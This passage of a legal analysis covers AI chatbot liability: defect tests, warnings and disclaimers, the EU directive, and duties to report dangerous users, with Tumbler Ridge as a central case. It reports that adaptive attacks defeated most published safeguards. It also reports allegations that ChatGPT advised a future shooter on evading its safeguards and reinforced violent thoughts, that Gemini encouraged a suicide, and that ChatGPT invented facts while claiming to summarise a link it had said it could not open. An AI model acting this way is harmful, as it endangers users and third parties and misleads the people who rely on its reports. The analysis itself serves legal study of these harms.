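Published success rates can also overstate how well a safeguard works. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities retested 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A provider that has tested its filter only against a fixed list of old attacks therefore knows little about what a persistent user can do, and a claimant's expert will probably point this out.

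The ChatGPT cases involve distressed users more than cunning ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October it reported that clinicians had found 52% fewer unsatisfactory answers from its updated GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This shows that OpenAI could build a noticeably safer design, but a court can't use the figure to determine how many injuries that design would have prevented, because the company measured answers and not what happened to people afterwards.

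A risk-utility test has to include the harm of refusing too much. A nurse may need to know a lethal dose, and a teenager may need explicit words to describe abuse. In *OR-Bench*, a benchmark presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, Cui and colleagues gave models many requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. Providers could therefore argue that the safer design a claimant proposes would be a worse product.

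OpenAI has tried to weaken that trade-off with safe completion, a training method it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method trains the model to focus on whether its answer would be dangerous rather than on whether the user is honest. If a user asks how much current it takes to ignite a firework, the model can explain the general principle and leave out the details that would help a bomber. OpenAI reported that this made the model both safer and more helpful on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The method suits a company that doesn't know its customers, because safety depends less on working out who is asking.

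### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have settled by statute much of what American judges still dispute. The Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

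Whether content can be a defective product is still partly unsettled. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that information is not a product, and give media files and e-books as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached the same result under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had printed a remedy that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed it was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An AI provider will argue that a wrong answer about mushrooms is also just information. The forager who relied on it will reply that his complaint is about the system that produced the answer, which the directive expressly treats as a product.

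A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is closer to the consumer-expectations test than to section 2(b), and claimants don't formally have to prove an alternative design. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, for example because of inattention or the way children behave.

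That helps the girl with the eating disorder more than the woman in the holiday picture, because the behaviour of the woman's former partner was plainly unreasonable. The woman can point to another article, under which a manufacturer's liability is not reduced just because a third party also contributed to the damage. But she has to prove the defect first, and it is uncertain whether people are entitled to expect a tool to resist deliberate abuse. She can at least argue that they are, because the directive makes courts consider cybersecurity requirements, which exist to protect against hostile outsiders.

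She must also have suffered a type of damage the directive covers. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. If she develops depression and a doctor diagnoses it, she may qualify. If her only harm is a lost job or an invasion of privacy, she has to claim under other laws.

The rules of proof may change more than the definition of a product does. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply with the order, or if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

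Another presumption, particularly well suited to AI, applies when a case's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. If the claimant shows that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, the court presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. In the United States, a claimant gets broad disclosure once her case survives a motion to dismiss, but normally gets no such help with the burden of proof.

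England no longer follows changes in EU law. It keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was based on the old directive and doesn't clearly cover software that is supplied without a physical object. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

Chatbots already on the EU market by December 9 remain under the old directive. But if a provider substantially modifies a system after that date, including through a software update, the system counts as newly placed on the market and the new rules apply. Most large providers replace or retrain their models several times a year, so the old rules may not protect them for long.

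## When is a warning enough?

Most chatbots already display a line of small type near the text box warning users that AI can make mistakes, and their terms of use include an instruction to check the answers. Providers will cite both when someone gets hurt, because a warning costs far less than a filter or an age check.

### What a provider has to warn about

Under section 2(c) of the 1998 restatement on products, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. A provider doesn't have to warn about a danger that no reasonable testing would have revealed, but it can't escape the duty by not testing.

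If the provider discovers a danger after the sale, section 10 may require it to issue a warning. Courts consider how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify and reach the people affected, and whether the risk justifies the effort of giving a warning. Reaching users is easier for a chatbot provider, which can show every user a message the same day, than for a toaster manufacturer, which often doesn't know who owns its toasters.

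Sellers don't have to warn about obvious or generally known dangers. The commentary explains that people who see too many pointless warnings stop reading the useful ones. Providers can argue that everyone now knows chatbots get things wrong, and they are probably right. But a user who knows this may still not know that safeguards can weaken in a long conversation, as OpenAI has acknowledged. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a danger is obvious, the jury decides.

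The restatement has no formula for an adequate warning. Courts consider a warning's content, clarity and forcefulness, and who is likely to read it. "Don't eat a wild mushroom because this chart says it is safe; some poisonous species look the same and can destroy your liver" names a particular danger and how to avoid it, which "AI can make mistakes" does not. A company can't print such a specific warning for every possible use, but it doesn't need to, because the tool can display the mushroom warning only when someone asks about mushrooms.

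A claimant must also show that a proper warning would have prevented her injury. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, an article written while the 1998 restatement was still in draft, explains that most courts presumed it would have. It defends this presumption, arguing that sellers would otherwise have too little incentive to warn.

Sometimes a user's parent also needs the warning. In *Garcia*, the case about the 14-year-old who died by suicide, his mother alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers. Judge Conway held that this allegation was enough for the failure-to-warn claim to proceed, according to Rinkerman (2026) in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*.

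### Why a good label didn't save a tyre maker

In the Texas Supreme Court case *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), nobody called the warning inadequate. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against mounting it on a 16.5-inch rim or leaning over it during inflation, and included a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez did both, though he believed the rim was the right size because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it.

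He argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim. Competitors had adopted one by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after making this tyre. Goodrich replied that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label. It relied on comment j to section 402A of the older restatement, under which a seller who gives a warning may assume people will read and heed it.

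The court rejected that comment and upheld the award of compensation. It preferred comment l to section 2 of the 1998 restatement, under which a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A company has to design a risk out of a product if it reasonably can and a warning would leave much of the risk in place. In the commentary's example, a worker slipped while jumping onto a moving garbage truck and lost a foot in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but a warning can't stop someone from slipping, and a guard might have saved his foot.

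Critics object that comment l rewards people who ignore simple instructions and gives too little weight to personal responsibility. The Texas judges partly answered this objection by treating the warning as one factor for the jury. They considered the small number of reported accidents involving tyres with this label relevant but not decisive. A provider in a state that still uses section 402A, such as Florida, can cite comment j, but the Texas court refused to follow that comment even though Texas also uses section 402A.

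Comment l also helps providers, because under it adequate warnings will normally make a product reasonably safe when no alternative design can reasonably avoid the risk. Nobody has built a general-purpose model that never produces false statements. A provider that has done what it reasonably can to reduce errors therefore has a good argument that a clear warning is enough for those that remain. The argument is much weaker for nude pictures of real people, because competitors' tools already block them.

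### Who can act on a warning

Suppose a woman with a cold asks a chatbot whether she can take a decongestant with her blood pressure tablets. The chatbot wrongly tells her that she can, but adds that it may be mistaken and that a pharmacist can check in a minute. She has good reason to call a pharmacist, because she wants a correct answer, is calm enough to take in the warning, and has someone to ask.

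Adam Raine's situation was very different. He was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Frattone and Ruggeri (2025), in *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens*, report that OpenAI's own logs recorded 213 mentions of suicide, and that his parents' suit includes a claim that the company failed to warn users about psychological harm and addiction. OpenAI has answered in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, there is reason to doubt that another notice would have helped him much. A crisis message may well help someone else, or at another time, but it depends on the judgement of a person whose judgement is impaired. His parents want a court order that would mainly require changes to the tool, including age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

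Warning a user doesn't protect a third party whom the user means to hurt, as with the woman in the holiday picture. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Warning her or the police is a separate duty, which depends on what the company knew about him.

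But if the user is honest, a warning can also protect people who never see it. If a chatbot tells a father to double-check his daughter's dose and he does, the warning protects her. The best-known case in which AI disclaimers helped a provider win in court also involved an honest user.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open documents online, but after further attempts it produced a summary. That summary said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money, which ChatGPT had made up. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, Riehl had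 the real complaint to check against and worked out within about 90 minutes that the story was false.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three independent grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages. The disclaimers mattered most to the first ground. OpenAI had repeatedly told users that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't read the link and that its information ended in September 2021.

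The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomed the ruling in *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they publish. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the claim was too weak for the case to offer many lessons, since Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage and did not answer OpenAI's expert. Mind Matters' *Case Study* (2025) reported in November that the case was on appeal.

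The reasoning on disclaimers fits defamation better than physical injury. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so a disclaimer can defeat the claim by changing how a reasonable reader understands the words. If the woman with the cold takes the tablets and has a stroke, a claim for her injury depends instead on whether the tool was reasonably safe and came with an adequate warning. Under comment l, even a good warning may not excuse a poor design.

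Riehl was also unusually well protected, because he knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, had the original document and didn't believe the answer. Someone injured by following false advice has, almost by definition, believed it. A provider can't rely on its terms of use to avoid liability for that injury either, because under section 18 of the 1998 restatement a seller's disclaimer doesn't bar a product liability claim for injury to a person.

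Judge Cason's reasoning on negligence may apply more easily to injury claims. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. The judge replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however much care it took. A provider facing an injury claim can make the same argument if it has evidence that it took care. But Goldman points out that the judge gave weight to industry practice, which a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets itself.

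Tedone expects a similar claim to be hard to win in England, for a different reason. The claimant must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

### When a provider may leave the warning to a deployer

Many people use a model through another company's product and never see the provider's own website or terms. Under the commentary to section 2, the supplier may rely on that company to pass on a warning if doing so is reasonable. Courts consider how serious the risk is, how likely the company is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could effectively warn users itself.

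The California Supreme Court applied this approach in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), about a broker that had supplied asbestos to a pipe manufacturer. A supplier can discharge its duty by adequately warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer it knows is aware of the danger. But it must also actually and reasonably rely on that buyer to warn people further down the supply chain. The buyer's expertise alone was not enough, and the broker lost. Florida's Supreme Court also made reasonable reliance the test in *Aubin*, another asbestos case.

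Suppose a provider sells access to its model to a hospital, which uses it to draft letters that doctors check. The provider can tell the hospital about known weaknesses and reasonably expect the doctors to allow for them. Under a similar rule for prescription drugs, the manufacturer usually warns the doctor, who knows the patient. Now suppose the customer is a start-up selling a companion app to lonely teenagers. The risk is graver, no trained person checks the model's output before users see it, and the start-up may not want to put off customers with an alarming notice. A contract clause requiring a warning is weak evidence that the provider reasonably relied on the start-up to give one if the provider never checks the app for it.

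An AI provider also has less excuse than an asbestos supplier for leaving the warning to someone else. Asbestos dust reached workers without the sack and its label, but a model's answer reaches the user in words, so the provider can train the model to include a warning in the answer. It can also forbid deployers to switch the warning off. The deployer still knows its audience better, so in many cases both companies should warn.

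### Whether people heed AI disclaimers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most encouraging result, from an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They answered alone, then saw advice from an AI model that was sometimes wrong, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice. The disclaimer made people better at telling when to follow the model and when to trust themselves on the logic questions, but not on the bean counts. The two other measures, highlighting uncertain words and giving hints instead of answers, did not improve that judgement on either task. In general, the measures reduced reliance on bad advice partly by reducing reliance on all advice.

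*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual one-line disclaimer. The study randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the disclaimer or one of four sets of cards explaining the risks, with examples. People who saw the disclaimer rated their trust in AI for health information at 3.13 out of 5, and those who saw cards rated it at 2.73. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones did. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, or change their preference for a chatbot over a web search when they wanted emotional company, the use at issue in several of the suicide cases.

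That experiment measured attitudes, and every group saw a disclaimer, so it can't show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect. Participants also had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which few commercial apps would require.

Smaller studies are less encouraging. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 medical conversations and found no consistent link between disclaimers and plans to seek a second opinion. About 36% agreed that one inaccurate piece of advice, about a headache with disturbed vision, was accurate. The scenarios weren't randomised, so the result is only suggestive. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or putting it in bold. That survey is weak evidence because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them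 at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice, which improved results in only one experiment.

A provider accused of failing to warn can use this evidence to rebut the presumption that the claimant would have heeded a better warning. But the less people heed warnings, the stronger the argument under comment l that the provider should have changed the design. A claimant who pleads both failure to warn and defective design can therefore use the provider's own expert testimony to support the design claim.

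### Medical disclaimers have become rare

Most models have stopped giving medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 real health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. Across all the models, 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions included one, so the woman with the cold probably wouldn't have seen one.

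The 2022 figure is less reliable than the trend because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also accessed the models through the API, so they didn't count warnings displayed on a chatbot's own website. They deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor from the count.

That omission matters. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) audited 41 models from eight developers, using 35,055 answers about mental health. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was an AI or unqualified, and 21 of the models gave one less than 2% of the time. Yet 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, rising to 95% when the question came from a patient or a relative. A language model did the counting, and on a sample of answers it found such advice in 85%, while human readers found it in 74%. The questions also differed from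 the earlier study's, so the 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have become more common again.

"Ask your pharmacist" is arguably the better warning because it tells the user what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they come with advice on how to respond. But a provider can't easily claim credit for a warning that depends on which model the user gets. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave a disclaimer in about nine out of ten answers, while a later model in the same family hardly ever did.

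### Notices that statutes require

Legislatures have begun to require notices for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Where a reasonable person could be misled, and always for users known to be minors | For every user, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
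| Reminder to take a break | At least every three hours for known minors | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
| Sexual material | Reasonable measures to keep it from known minors | No rule |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

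California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, including meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it may cover a general chatbot that people use as a friend. New York's depends more on whether the company designed the system to simulate a relationship. Both exclude ordinary customer service bots. The EU's AI Act more broadly requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

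A notice that the chatbot isn't human corrects only the belief that it is, and it isn't clear that the teenagers in the best-known cases believed that. When Garcia's son was using Character.AI, it already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. The rules on self-harm are likely to matter more because they require the company to change what the system does. From July 2027, California companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report whether those users contacted the services.

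Several of California's protections apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor, so a company that never asks users their age may owe a 14-year-old less protection than a company that checks.

Neither notice protects a company from a lawsuit over its design. SB 243 expressly leaves other legal duties in place. Under section 4 of the 1998 restatement, a product that violates a product safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, but compliance is only evidence in the company's favour. A companion app that encourages a teenager to hurt himself could therefore be defective even if it reminds him every three hours that it is a machine.

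## What must a provider do when one user shows signs of danger?

A provider chooses its filters, warnings and age checks without knowing anything about a particular user, but it can learn a good deal about one person through monitoring. Sometimes it finds a red flag, a specific sign that this user is likely to cause harm. People usually have no legal duty to control others, but there is an exception for therapists, and some lawyers want courts to extend that exception to AI companies.

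### The *Tarasoff* case

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist concluded that Poddar belonged in a secure hospital and notified the campus police. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

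In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. A therapist might do that by warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other reasonable step. The court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. It found that the campus police officers who had questioned and released the patient, Poddar, had no such relationship with him and so had no duty to warn anyone. An AI company will argue that, like the officers, it has no such relationship with the user.

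*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) says that Poddar named his victim, but the court's opinion describes an unnamed girl whom the psychologist could readily identify. The court's version helps claimants a little, because a company can sometimes work out from a conversation whom the user means. But California still requires an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a teenager who had said he would kill some young child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he hadn't indicated which child. A threat against a school falls between *Tarasoff* and *Thompson*.

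By Lior's count, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 only permit it, and four do neither. California put the duty into a statute in 1985, and therapists there now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Washington's highest court went further in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), holding that the duty can cover anyone an outpatient foreseeably endangers, named or not. English courts have been more cautious. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that the health authority owed no duty to a four-year-old girl whom a psychiatric patient murdered, because nobody could have identified her as the victim beforehand.

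### The case for a narrow duty on AI companies

Lior wants courts to begin with a limited duty that covers conversations a company's own systems have flagged as dangerous. She prefers this to product liability because a court can ask a familiar question, whether the company should have stepped in once it had enough warning. The court needn't decide whether a chatbot is a product or explain how the model produced its answers. She also thinks disclosure does less harm here than in therapy, since technology companies owe their users weaker duties of confidentiality.

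That last point is less persuasive than the rest. Weak confidentiality rules make disclosure easier to justify legally without making it less harmful to the user. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist, and some will stop if they think the police may read what they write.

Lior acknowledges the difficulties. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and a company's moderators have less training and have never met the user. Often no particular victim can be identified. Because violent talk is common online, a company that must do more than warn may cut off or report many people who were only venting. A broad duty could also lead companies to watch everyone and pass what they learn to governments.

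Limiting the duty to flagged conversations deals reasonably well with the fear of surveillance, since companies already run the systems that flag them. It does little about the difficulty of prediction, because someone still has to read the flagged messages and guess whether the writer means them, as OpenAI's staff had to do in June 2025.

### Tumbler Ridge

That month, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

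Staff reportedly disagreed about this. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, some employees believed the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the police.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after her name became public. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She also injured about two dozen people.

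In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Days later, families of seven victims sued the company in San Francisco, as NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports. They allege that OpenAI was negligent in keeping quiet and that ChatGPT was a defective product. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar suits on September 2, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The province of British Columbia is also suing.

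The two sides agree on the outline of events but dispute most of the important points. Some claims about ChatGPT's replies come from two articles in Mother Jones magazine that relied partly on unnamed sources.

| Question | What OpenAI accepts | What claimants or reporters allege | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided not to call the police? | Its staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it without reporting it | Investigators judged the threat credible and recommended a report, but public-relations executives overruled them | The executive whom the claimants name had no part in the decision, and public relations did not influence it |
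| How did she come back? | She opened a second account, which its detection system missed | OpenAI failed to act while she carried on | It learned of the account after the shooting and then told the police |
| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It produced replies, which both sides now quote | It reinforced violent thoughts and advised her on getting round its safeguards | The claimants quote selectively: it refused over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times |
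| Did an update in autumn 2025 make it worse? | It changed the model | Violent material became easier to obtain | She complained about the new version, said she would use other tools, and cut her use by more than 90% |

OpenAI's figures come from a motion made public on December 7 and summarised in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The count of more than 1,800 refusals to one person helps OpenAI little without the number of dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered. The claimants can also present those refusals as warning signs, because each time the system recognised something it should not help with. The fall in her use is better evidence for OpenAI on causation, because it suggests that ChatGPT played a smaller part in the last months before the attack.

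### OpenAI's motions and the unsealed chats

OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases concern the province's law and institutions (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuit*). The choice of court could also affect how much plaintiffs recover, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

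In the motion that became public in December, OpenAI also denies that it has a therapist's duty to warn. In the Florida State University case, Law360 reported, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plan. That argument is harder to make here because, whatever its reviewers concluded in June 2025, they had read messages alarming enough to justify a ban. OpenAI's better argument is that knowing about a danger doesn't create a duty without the right kind of relationship, which is what protected the campus police in *Tarasoff*. Courts have never had to decide whether a company whose chatbot talks to someone for months has such a relationship with that person.

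The claimants must also prove that a report would have prevented the shooting. They need evidence of what the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) would have done in June 2025 about a young person's messages to a chatbot, and of whether that action would still have made a difference eight months later. Police records may provide some of that evidence, which is one reason OpenAI wants the case heard where it can compel local witnesses to testify.

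On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat logs unsealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She kept only narrow parts sealed, including conversations about weapons and explosives. She refused to seal the sexual material because the cases depend partly on how ChatGPT answered someone who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems.

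The order doesn't decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. But Corley also found that the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Even if it does, the Act allows providers to disclose information in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, though it doesn't require them to. So a provider will struggle to argue that the Act forbade it to report a credible and urgent threat to the police.

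### How OpenAI's reporting threshold has changed

According to Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, OpenAI said the June account had not met the standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI kept some discretion even over cases that met this standard, since its published policy in 2025 was that it "may refer" them to law enforcement (heise online, *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*). It directed suicidal users to professional help and did not involve the police (Digital Watch, *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*).

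Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, faulted how the company assessed whether threats were credible and imminent, The Logic reported. But the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, and the rule itself may have been the problem, because a shooting eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for reporting accounts. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that a case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She added that the company would have reported the June account under the new criteria. She also said work on them had started "several months ago", which may have been before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught the account by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. In March, Canada's AI minister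 asked the company to recheck messages it had flagged over the previous year, and Altman told him this was already under way, according to The Logic.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) replaced "may refer" with a flat statement that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI set this rule itself and can change it again. A victim could argue that OpenAI took on a duty by publishing the rule, and a specific promise is at least closer to taking on a duty than the mission statement that Joshi cites.

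### Why most flags are wrong

A company can't simply forward its flags to the police, because even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who are not, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is right. The people wrongly flagged are crime novelists, angry teenagers and people describing a film.

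If human reviewers then check the flags, and pass on 80% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones, they refer 72 people who are planning violence and about 1,000 who aren't. About one referral in 15 is right. If each flag takes ten minutes to read, the reviewers need about 16,700 hours, which is a year's work for about ten people and easily affordable for a large company.

If investigators then looked more closely at each referral and kept 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, they would end up with about 65 people who are planning violence and 50 who aren't. More than half of the reports to the police would be right, but the company would have missed about 35 of the 100 dangerous users. Real investigators would probably do worse, because they read much the same messages as the reviewers and would tend to make the same mistakes.

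A court could hardly say that a company knows a user is dangerous when the chance is only one in 1,100. It has much better grounds once a trained person has read the conversation and believes the threat, as the Tumbler Ridge claimants say happened. This difference in probability also explains why Lior regards that case as relatively straightforward, since the system flagged the account and people reviewed it.

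### *Gavalas v. Google*

In a suit filed on March 4, 2026, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew his son, Jonathan Gavalas, into what Gavalas saw as a romance and encouraged him to end his life. According to Lior, the father also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted or suspended it. During that time Gavalas reportedly uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself in tears, telling the chatbot that he loved it.

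Flags on one account usually have a common cause, so thirty-eight of them are probably much weaker evidence than thirty-eight independent signs of danger would be. A novelist working on a murder scene, for example, might set off the same detector every night for a month. "Sensitive content" is also a far wider category than threats of violence. The number of flags is better evidence that a person should have reviewed the conversations than that Google knew what would happen. If nobody read any of the flagged conversations, Google would have to explain why it ran a detector and ignored the results. If somebody did read them, the claim would be much closer to the one over Tumbler Ridge.

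The father can establish a duty more easily than the families in Tumbler Ridge can, because his son was Google's own user rather than a stranger attacked by one. It is less clear what Google should have done. The duty to warn in *Tarasoff* depends on there being somebody else to warn, and the company may not be able to identify anyone to contact about an adult who is a danger to himself. Lior suggests asking all users, including adults, to name an emergency contact.

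### Choosing a response

A company that sees signs that a user may be dangerous has several options short of calling the police, including refusing the user's requests. A mistaken report can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, which is far worse than the few minutes a user loses to a mistaken refusal.

| Response | When it fits | Harm if the flag is wrong | Main weakness |
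|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger refusals | Any sign, even a weak one | The user gets less help with a thriller or a history essay | The user can switch to another tool |
| Human review | One serious flag, or a run of lesser ones | A stranger reads private messages | It protects nobody until the company acts on it |
| Suspension | A clear breach of the rules on violence | The user loses work, and perhaps a source of comfort | The company can no longer see what the user is planning |
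| Blocking a return | After a ban for violence | People who share a device or payment card may lose access | A determined user may still get back in |
| Telling a parent or chosen contact | Acute distress or a risk of self-harm | The user's family or friends learn something private | The user may have named nobody, or the contact may be the one in danger |
| Telling the police | A credible threat to others | Police question or detain a harmless person | The police may be unable to act, or decide not to |

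OpenAI says it uses nearly all of these. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert about possible acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. Adults can now nominate a trusted contact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026) reports that the company may contact this person if the user discusses self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern. Because the feature responds to talk of self-harm, it would not have helped the victims in Tumbler Ridge.

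Suspension is the response most likely to make a provider think it has dealt with the danger when it hasn't. Poddar stopped seeing his psychologist after the police questioned him, and from then on nobody who understood the danger was in touch with him. A ban can have the same effect. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar from one account and then lost track of her, although it had just learned that she might be dangerous. When a company bans someone over threats of violence, it should therefore decide at the same time whether to tell anyone, and watch closely for a new account. Verifying users' identities would make a new account easier to spot, but everyone else would lose some privacy.

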